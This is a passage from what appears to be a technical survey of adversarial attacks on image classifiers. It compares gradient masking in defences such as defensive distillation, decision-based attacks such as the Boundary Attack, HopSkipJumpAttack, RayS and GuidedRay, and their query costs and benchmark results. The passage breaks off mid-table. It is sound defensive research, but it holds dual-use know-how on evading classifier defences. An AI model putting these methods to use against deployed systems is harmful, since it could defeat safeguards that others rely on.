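For some of these defences, the table compares the accuracy their designers reported with the accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' adapted attacks, all with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

| Defence | Data | Designers' figure | After adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
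| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The adapted attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences. The exception was Defense-GAN, which replaces an input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The study is strong evidence that obfuscated gradients hide a model's weakness, but all of its attacks used gradients, so it did not test how well a decision-based attack would have done against the same defences.

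Gradient masking still occurs in newer defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under a 400-step PGD attack with a large perturbation budget, all of them failed except Hyperprior. Since any classifier should fail when the budget is large enough, the study attributed Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masking.

A defender can also change the labels deliberately. Chen and colleagues mention adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs, which puts a band of "unknown" answers along the old boundary. An attacker who needs a definite wrong label must then cross the whole band, which takes a larger perturbation, but one who is content with "unknown" needs a smaller perturbation than before.

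### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-documented case of masking by scale. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced it as a way to make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender proceeds as follows:

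1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those probabilities, also at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

During training, the softmax function divides the logits by 100, so the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

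Suppose the correct class would normally lead its only rival by 5. The rival's probability is then 0.0067, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap has the same size, which is small but usable. After distillation the gap is about 500, and the derivative is about exp(−500), or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), exp(−λ) becomes exactly zero at λ = 103.3 in 32-bit arithmetic and at λ = 744.4 in 64-bit arithmetic. A gap of 500 therefore erases the gradient in the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use, but not entirely in the 64-bit format. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 17 already rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1, which removes that class's contribution to the gradient.

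The original experiments ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. The success rate of the attack, which could change up to 112 input values, fell to 0.5% on MNIST, as mentioned earlier, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The designers took the tiny gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive. But they also noted that lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities "without changing the relative ordering of classes". The labels therefore stay the same, so a decision-based attack gets identical answers at T = 100 and T = 1.

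A distilled network that gives identical answers at two temperatures may still differ in robustness from an ordinary network, because the two have different weights and their boundaries may lie in different places. Brendel and colleagues therefore ran the Boundary Attack on both, giving it only the top label. They compared the attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step based on the loss gradient. The table gives median squared L2 distances per coordinate, as in the original paper, and converts the Boundary Attack's results to ordinary L2 distances for pixel values from 0 to 1.

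| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | Fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boundary Attack, L2 distance | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations for the standard and distilled networks as fairly similar. That is accurate for MNIST, where the L2 distance rose by 8%. On CIFAR-10 the squared distance more than doubled, so the L2 distance rose by about half. A perturbation of 0.20 is still very small, so the defence clearly failed, but distillation may have had some effect.

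Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack produced a similar pattern. In targeted attacks, its mean distance rose with distillation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Two very different attacks therefore needed noticeably larger perturbations on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. The boundary may have moved outwards a little, or the networks may have differed by chance, since training is random. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation with the mean distance (−0.05). If distillation adds some robustness, a higher temperature does not appear to increase it.

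Chen and colleagues confirmed the result for MNIST with HopSkipJumpAttack, which used far fewer queries. They report that it fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, within an L∞ distance of 0.3. Within an L2 distance of 3.0, it succeeded on 91% with 2,000 queries. They found that distillation had little effect on how many queries the attack needed, as expected from the invariance argument.

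### The case for an adapted white-box attack

FGSM is a weak baseline for comparison with the Boundary Attack. A researcher with access to the model can adapt a gradient-based attack to the defence, and such an attack had broken defensive distillation before the Boundary Attack existed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T before computing the gradient, which undid the change of scale. With two smaller modifications, a standard sparse attack then reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, changing an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. Their later L2 attack avoids the problem by using the logits directly. It also takes much less computation than the Boundary Attack, which needed nearly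 40 times as many passes through an undefended ResNet-50 in Brendel and colleagues' comparison.

A researcher with access to the model may have little reason to use labels alone if a white-box attack can do the same job more efficiently. The usual reply is that adapting an attack requires someone to work out why the original failed, and distillation shows that this can be difficult. Brendel and colleagues write that applying the same attacks to the logits brings success back to almost 100%, but one version of the sparse attack used the logits and still failed. It ranked pixels by their effect on all the classes' logits and gave each class equal weight, including classes with almost no chance of becoming the label. If a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, the attack did not change that pixel. Distillation made this flaw worse by making all the logits larger.

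Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation withstood FGSM. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing the logits by T, which should have restored the gradient, but FGSM still failed and they could not explain why. A researcher who had tried only this repair could easily have concluded that the defence was effective. The Boundary Attack worked unchanged, without anyone having to find out why FGSM failed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

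Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the defended network's gradient. They created adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a set amount. As they raised this lead to 40, the share of examples that also fooled the distilled network rose to 100%. A lead of about 20 was enough for examples to transfer between two ordinary networks.

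Decision-based and adapted attacks are therefore most useful together. If the decision-based attack does better, that is the warning sign described earlier. Doing worse is much weaker evidence that gradients are not masked, because a gradient-free attack normally does worse anyway. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the input. PGD was stronger on every model but one, and the study concluded that only that model masked its gradients. But SPSA used just 16 random samples per estimate for most models. On an image with 784 pixels, that gives a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so SPSA could do worse than PGD even on a model where partial masking weakens PGD. SPSA also relies on the model's scores, which can saturate along with the gradient.

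### Saturating networks and accidental masking

Scale can also hide gradients inside a network. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) added a training penalty that pushed each unit's activation towards the flat parts of its response curve. For a sigmoid unit, these are the two ends, where the output is close to 0 or 1. The resulting networks resisted FGSM and a stronger iterative attack, which failed in most cases even after 1,000 iterations.

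Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and inspected their gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of images, every element was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

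Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoid curves less steep, but only while computing the gradient. This hardly changed the activations and made the gradient large enough to use. When they tested the resulting images on the original saturated network, its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 96.6% under ordinary FGSM. For a network of ReLU units, they reduced the scale of the final layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They did not have the original code, so their networks may have differed from Nayebi and Ganguli's. Brendel and colleagues later listed saturation as a form of masking that decision-based attacks should overcome, but they reported Boundary Attack results for only one masking defence, distillation.

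Gradients can be hidden unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers that read marks on voting ballots and found zero gradients after ordinary training. The networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and a modified loss function made the attack work again. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that 4 of 19 published models had unusual logits, either very large or so close to zero that all classes received similar probabilities. For these four models, PGD with the standard cross-entropy loss overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with stronger attacks.

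Using the logits does not guarantee a reliable gradient either. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, notes that the Carlini-Wagner loss also changes with the scale of the logits. In principle, an extreme enough scale could mask its gradient too. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the label, as long as the computer can still distinguish the largest logit.

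### Walking along the boundary with gradients

The Brendel-Bethge attack is the gradient-based method mentioned earlier that follows the boundary inwards. It starts from the closest available image with a different label and finds the boundary with up to ten binary search steps. At each boundary point xₖ, it then chooses the step s that solves

minimise ‖xₖ + s − x*‖ₚ subject to b·s = c, ‖s‖² ≤ r and 0 ≤ xₖ + s ≤ 1.

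Here b is the gradient of the difference between two classes' log-probabilities, and c is the change needed to make that difference zero. The first constraint keeps the new point approximately on the boundary, r limits the step to a region where the boundary is roughly flat, and the last constraint keeps pixel values valid. In the earlier flat-boundary example, one step with a large enough r would go straight from (6, 8, 0, …, 0) to the closest boundary point, (6, 0, 0, …, 0).

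*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* argues that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary. On the boundary, the two leading classes have equal logits, so with two classes each has a probability of ½, whatever the scale of the logits. Distillation at T = 100 makes the logits 100 times larger, and the cross-entropy gradient is then nonzero in 32-bit arithmetic only where the gap between the logits would have been less than about 1 before scaling. An attack that starts at an image with an unscaled gap of 5 therefore starts with a zero gradient, while one that stays on the boundary avoids this problem. The Brendel-Bethge attack also uses the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits and does not saturate.

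The attack beat the best gradient-based attacks of its time in nearly every test, but the results do not show that it won because it avoided masked gradients. The first row gives robust accuracy at a budget chosen separately for each model, and the second gives median L2 distance. Both rows are for untargeted attacks, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| | Distilled MNIST | Adversarially trained MNIST | Undefended ResNet-50 |
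|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: PGD / Brendel-Bethge | 32.1% / 31.2% | 60.1% / 49.1% | 51.0% / 37.0% |
| L2: Carlini-Wagner / Brendel-Bethge | 1.09 / 1.07 | 3.24 / 1.15 | 0.14 / 0.13 |

The older attacks did almost as well on the distilled network, the model best known for masking gradients, so PGD evidently had a usable gradient in this test. The largest L∞ gain came on ResNet-50, which had no defence to mask its gradients. Following the boundary must therefore help for other reasons too, such as avoiding poor local optima near the original image. The adversarially trained MNIST network had the largest L2 gain, and the section on norms explains what is unusual about it.

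The L2 version came close to its final result after only about 10 to 20 queries, each of which could include a gradient, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often needed several hundred iterations. A researcher with access to a differentiable model can therefore follow the boundary without needing as many queries as the Boundary Attack. But the method requires a differentiable function that equals zero on the boundary. For a thermometer-encoded network, the researcher would first have to build a smooth substitute for the encoding, as in BPDA. The method would also fail if it used the gradient of a margin of the form S³, because that gradient is zero on the boundary. The Boundary Attack would work on either model without modification.

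## Query costs measured on undefended models

Attacks that don't use gradients need more queries. The difference is easiest to measure on an undefended network, where gradient-based attacks also work and show how small a perturbation can be.

### The Boundary Attack against gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the nearest class boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats until the label changes.

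The paper gives squared distances per coordinate without stating the pixel scale, but a scale from 0 to 1 fits well. On that scale, its results for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack convert to L2 distances of 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 for VGG-19 on ImageNet, close to the 0.33 and 0.96 that Chen and colleagues cite for the same attack. If the original scale ran from 0 to 255, the converted distances would be 255 times smaller. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks and assumes the usual input size for each network.

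| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on everything except MNIST, and DeepFool found smaller ones than both on all three ImageNet networks. Carlini-Wagner ran with its default settings and could probably have done better. In the later test of the Brendel-Bethge attack, Carlini-Wagner reached a perturbation size of 0.14 on a ResNet-50. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were larger than Carlini-Wagner's, by about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on VGG-19.

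The attacks differed much more in the number of network passes they needed than in the size of their perturbations. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, which compute gradients. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes, about 27,000 times as many in total as DeepFool, and its perturbation was slightly larger.

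Most of those queries refined the perturbation with little practical benefit. An L2 distance of 0.12 spread over 150,528 coordinates is a typical change of 0.08 brightness levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it could not hold such a perturbation. Brendel and colleagues note that the attack needs far fewer queries to reach a perturbation that people cannot see. The number of queries needed for a usable attack therefore depends on the distance the attacker will accept, and later studies usually report the distance reached after a fixed number of queries.

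### HopSkipJumpAttack at equal budgets

Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack on the same images from the same kind of starting point. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 images from ten ImageNet classes. Each cell gives the median L2 distance after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Test | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86, 31.95, 2.71 | 33.60, 13.91, 5.26 | 9.75, 2.30, 0.84 |
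| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49, 82.91, 40.92 | 84.38, 71.83, 53.78 | 71.99, 38.79, 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78, 2.34, 0.27 | 2.07, 0.77, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.21, 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83, 5.91, 0.59 | 8.21, 4.76, 1.06 | 2.53, 0.41, 0.21 |

Both networks in the table are ResNets. In every row, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. In the untargeted ImageNet test, the typical change per coordinate after 1,000 queries was 6 brightness levels for HopSkipJumpAttack and 24 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, it was 0.6 levels for HopSkipJumpAttack and 1.8 for the Boundary Attack.

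The Boundary Attack improved very little between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then cut its untargeted ImageNet distance by a factor of 12. Poor early step sizes are a likely reason, since Brunner and colleagues found that the attack's automatic step-size adjustment works badly in short runs. On ImageNet, OPT was well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries, but the Boundary Attack was ahead at 20,000 in both targeted and untargeted tests.

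HopSkipJumpAttack is faster than the Boundary Attack, but it doesn't necessarily find adversarial examples closer to the original image. On MNIST, where 20,000 queries bring both attacks near convergence, their median untargeted distances were 1.48 and 1.50. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged after 25,000 queries. Its median distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84, about seven times the distance the Boundary Attack reached on a ResNet-50 with 1.2 million queries.

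Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack matches gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, in a comparison of targeted attacks. They report a similar result on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but there they compare untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack with targeted Carlini-Wagner, whose task is harder. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner reached 0.18 in the 2017 comparison, so the gap on large photographs remained wide.

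Only the L2 comparison between HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack is fair, because the Boundary Attack minimises the L2 norm, while HopSkipJumpAttack has a separate version for L∞. HopSkipJumpAttack's measured lead is even greater in the L∞ norm. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, its median untargeted distance was 0.017, against 0.234 for the Boundary Attack.

### Why targeted attacks cost more

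Any input classified as the target label is also misclassified, so the closest targeted adversarial example can't be closer to the original than the closest untargeted one. In Brendel and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 1.22 for targeted attacks and 0.21 for untargeted ones. Part of the gap seen at a fixed query budget would therefore remain even if the attacker used more queries.

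A targeted attack also must cover a greater distance, because it usually starts from an unrelated photograph. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a start may trap the attack in a poor local minimum, and Vo and colleagues later found this in their hard cases.

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks is much wider on datasets with more classes. After 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack's median targeted distance was twice its median untargeted distance. The ratio was about 11 with a ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but 100 classes, and 17 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images.

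Attacks that search among sign directions, such as RayS, may fail to find the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a ray reached a randomly chosen target class when its signs came from the difference between the original image and another image. If the other image was from a different class than the target, the ray reached the target class 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on ImageNet. With an image of the target class, the rates were 39%, 12% and 10%. RayS, which uses no target image, found a ray to the target class within 10,000 queries in 42% of trials on CIFAR-10 and in none on ImageNet.

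### Searching fewer dimensions

QEBA, from 2020, estimates the boundary's normal as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but saves queries by drawing its random probes from a smaller subspace. Xu and colleagues list three kinds of subspace it uses, based on spatial transformations, low frequencies (smooth patterns) and intrinsic features of images.

Xu and colleagues compared QEBA and many other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v4 (a convolutional network) and Swin (a vision transformer) as targets. The table shows mean L2 distances for some of the attacks. ARS-OPT is their own method, "small space" marks a version that draws its random directions from a 9,408-dimensional space, and PARS-OPT adds gradients from substitute models.

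| Attack | Inception, untargeted, 2,000 | Inception, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 31.11 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 | 34.28 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
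| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, small space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes, small space | 20.52 | 3.45 | 8.33 | 19.84 | 3.85 | 4.80 |

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, QEBA reached 8.08 after 4,000 queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack was still at 11.65 after 10,000. QEBA saved fewer queries on Swin, where it needed between 6,000 and 8,000 to match HopSkipJumpAttack's result after 10,000.

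The two versions of ARS-OPT give cleaner evidence, because they differ only in the space from which they sample random directions. Sampling from the smaller space cut the mean distance by 40% to 60% in every 10,000-query and 20,000-query test in the table. This supports the idea that the normals to these networks' decision boundaries are much smoother than random directions.

These absolute distances cannot be compared directly with those in other studies. Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.30 for HopSkipJumpAttack on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, while Xu and colleagues report means between 17 and 28 on Swin after 4,000 and 6,000 queries. The two studies used different summary statistics, networks and test images.

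### Geometric search without a gradient estimate

SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, uses no queries to estimate a direction. It picks a random direction and searches in the plane containing that direction, the original image and the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line through the current point. The point on the line closest to the original is the foot of a perpendicular, so it lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point. SurFree tests positions on this circle on both sides of the current point, then refines the best angle by binary search. If it finds no adversarial image on either side, it tries another direction.

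In the earlier example of a flat boundary at distance 6 in 3,072 dimensions, this helps much more when the attack is still far away. From a boundary point at distance 100, a typical random direction lets the attack move to about 96 with a few queries. From distance 10, the same trial reaches only 9.997.

SurFree was ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack after 2,000 untargeted queries on both networks but behind after 6,000. Like SurFree, the later attack CGBA-H searches along a circular arc and draws on a small subspace. It did nearly as well as QEBA, with means of 4.10 on Inception-v4 and 7.81 on Swin after 10,000 untargeted queries.

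### Approximate distances

RayS runs a binary search each time it finds a better direction. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker can choose between directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary. Their attack creates two candidate directions by flipping the signs in two neighbouring blocks separately, then tests both at the best radius so far. If both fail, the attack discards them. If just one succeeds, that one becomes the new best direction.

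If both candidates are adversarial, the attack tries smaller radii until only one is. Suppose both are adversarial at a radius of 0.4 and neither is at 0.2. If only the second is adversarial at 0.3, the attack keeps that direction and records 0.3 as its approximate distance. The true distance may be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, but the attack doesn't need the exact value.

If each candidate succeeds at the tested radius with probability a, independently of the other, exactly one succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This is highest, at ½, when a = ½, so the best radius to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. Separating the candidates then takes two rounds on average, or four queries. The ADBA-md version estimates this median from a distribution that Wang and colleagues fitted in advance. It used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six ImageNet networks, while a binary search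 in RayS used about ten.

The total saving was smaller, because less exact comparisons also reduce the progress made at each step. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, ADBA-md reduced the mean number of queries by 35% to 58% compared with RayS. On ResNet-50, the mean fell from 1,244 to 686 and the median from 721 to 273, and both attacks succeeded on about 99% of the 1,000 images. The published table may contain a copying error, because it gives the same mean (733.6) and median (358) for RayS on one network and HopSkipJumpAttack on another.

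### Hints from substitute models

An attacker who has a substitute model can use its gradient as one of the directions to test. This hybrid attack's query count doesn't include the work of obtaining the substitute.

Substitute models help most at the start of an attack. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the mean distance after 2,000 queries was 46.60 without substitutes, 14.02 with one and 9.91 with two. The choice of substitute also matters. Against Swin, a ResNet-50 alone reduced the distance after 2,000 queries only from 41.91 to 29.26, while adding ConViT, a transformer like Swin, reduced it to 12.73.

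In targeted attacks, the advantage of using substitutes had almost disappeared in the full space after 20,000 queries. In the smaller space, substitutes made the result worse on both networks (8.33 against 7.38, and 4.80 against 3.79). By then the attacker has made enough queries to learn about the target directly, and misleading information from a substitute can do more harm than good.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

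ARS-OPT, the 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to Sign-OPT, as described earlier. It estimates the gradient at a point between the current direction and a direction based on its earlier moves. In the table above, momentum helped most in targeted attacks, where it cut Sign-OPT's mean distance on Swin from 19.95 to 6.96. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries.

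Xu and colleagues conclude that their methods beat 13 earlier attacks. The best version did in each test, but after 10,000 queries on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT only narrowly beat an earlier substitute-based attack, 3.05 against 3.12. Among attacks that don't use substitutes, QEBA was still ahead of both versions of ARS-OPT in untargeted attacks on that network.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues designed DPAttack for much smaller query budgets. It first builds a starting direction without querying the model. It divides the original image into small blocks, measures how strongly each frequency varies from block to block, and draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies. The signs of this noise are the starting direction. On ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along this direction, compared with 0.339 along ADBA's starting direction and 0.533 along that of RayS.

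DPAttack then compares pairs of sign flips, much as ADBA does, but it never splits a run of neighbouring values that share a sign in the starting direction. This avoids some of the gain cancellation described earlier. With blocks 8 pixels wide, an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 such runs, compared with 150,528 coordinates.

The table shows the share of 200 images that each attack fooled on ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

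| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack clearly saves queries at small budgets, but its lead at 1,000 queries is close to what chance could produce with 200 images. A version with a fixed block size fooled 37% of the images with ten queries. Noise of the right kind was enough to fool these images with hardly any search, partly because the limit allows every colour value to change by nearly 13 levels out of 255. Liu and colleagues chose the fixed block size by its average success across budgets, which slightly inflates its results. The version in the table selects the size for each image, which takes about 15 queries.

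A larger network, a version of CLIP trained on pictures and captions, took more queries to fool. At the same limit, DPAttack succeeded on 50% of images with 100 queries and 78.5% with 1,000, while ADBA succeeded on 20.5% and 61%.

Targeted attacks still need thousands of queries. GuidedRay, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, uses an image of the target class to find a first direction. It changes this image at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. It then takes the signs of the difference between the changed image and the original input, and tests one point along the resulting ray. When the model assigns a tested point to the target class, the attack switches to the RayS search.

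On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 31% of images with 1,000 queries and 81% with 5,000. Bounce, the next best attack with 5,000 queries, reached 69.5%. On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on 25% of images with 1,000 queries and 40% with 5,000, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack with 5,000. However, the ImageNet limit was 0.2, which permits clearly visible changes of up to 51 brightness levels. For untargeted attacks on the same ImageNet network at a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay and RayS performed almost equally, succeeding on about 68% of images with 1,000 queries and 93% to 94% with 5,000.

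GuidedRay's targeted results depend heavily on how many images of the target class the attacker has. With 30 images instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose from 40% to 77%. One supporting figure is doubtful. Yuan and colleagues report that the single-point test accepts 47% of directions from unaltered target images on ImageNet, but a scan of 200 points along such directions succeeds only 10% of the time. Scanning 200 points should succeed at least as often as testing one, so either the two tests differed or one figure is wrong.

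### Which comparisons are fair

Papers sometimes report such different results for the same older attack that a new attack looks better than it is. In Wang and colleagues' test, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled ResNet-50 on only 12.7% of images with 10,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.05. Chen and colleagues had found a median distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were well within that limit. Different images and network weights could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

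HopSkipJumpAttack had a similarly low success rate in Liu and colleagues' tests, at 21% with 5,000 queries. Half of its successes came within 149 queries, and the rate barely rose between budgets of 200 and 5,000. A slow attack would have kept improving, so this version probably stalled. The large leads over HopSkipJumpAttack that both studies report are therefore weak evidence. Their comparisons with RayS are more reliable, because RayS worked well in both.

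The GuidedRay study has the same problem with untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 19% of images at a limit of 0.03. Its targeted baselines look sound. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 52% of CIFAR-10 images within 0.03 after 5,000 queries, which is consistent with the median of 0.028 that Chen and colleagues reported for the same task. However, RayS had no target image in the main targeted comparison, while the other attacks did. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS the same target image in a separate test on CIFAR-100, it improved modestly but stayed far behind GuidedRay.

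Average query counts can mislead too, because these studies average only over successful attacks. On ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues report a median of 401 queries for HopSkipJumpAttack, which succeeded only on the easiest 12.7% of images, and 721 for RayS, which succeeded on 98.8%.

Query counts also vary between studies of the same attack. For RayS on ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05, the median was 721 queries in one study and 263 in another. For ADBA, the medians were 339 and 102. ADBA's median was less than half that of RayS in both studies, so the relative saving varied less between them than either attack's query count.

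Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) puts 29 score-based and decision-based attacks into one codebase and runs them on the same images and networks. Its 630 evaluations of decision-based attacks cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, targeted and untargeted attacks, and the L2 and L∞ norms. On ResNet-50, CISA, which obtains approximate gradients from a substitute model, had the highest success rate and lowest average query count for both targeted and untargeted attacks under both norms. RayS was the best of the random-search attacks.

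The ranking doesn't separate the effect of better search from that of extra information, since CISA had a substitute model and RayS did not. Zheng and colleagues also ran most attacks in both norms, including some designed for only one, which puts those attacks at a disadvantage in the other. The benchmark covers methods up to 2023, so it cannot confirm or refute the claims made for ARS-OPT, DPAttack or GuidedRay.

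Zheng and colleagues found that the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and they attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. Results from the ADBA study only partly match this ranking. Its attack needed an average of 198 queries on VGG-19 and 652 on a related transformer, ViT-B/32, but 686 on ResNet-50.

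## Defended models tested again with decision-based attacks

The published robust accuracy of a defence usually comes from a test with PGD or another gradient-based attack. If a decision-based attack on the same model, with the same norm and perturbation budget, leaves a much lower accuracy, the published figure was too high.

### RayS on five CIFAR-10 defences

Chen and Gu ran RayS on five published models, all wide residual networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 test images, a perturbation limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image.

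Two of the defences, adversarial training and TRADES, were well established. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The other three were newer variants with higher published figures. Sensible adversarial training (SENSE) stops perturbing a training image as soon as the image fools the model. Feature scattering generates its training perturbations without using labels. Adversarial interpolation alters both the images and their labels.

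The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Cross-entropy" attacks maximise the negative log-probability of the correct class. "Margin" attacks compare the correct class with the highest-scoring other class, as the Carlini-Wagner loss does.

| Attack | Uses | Adversarial training | TRADES | SENSE | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
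| PGD, 100 steps | Gradients, cross-entropy | 50.6 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Gradients, margin | 51.5 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 68.9 |
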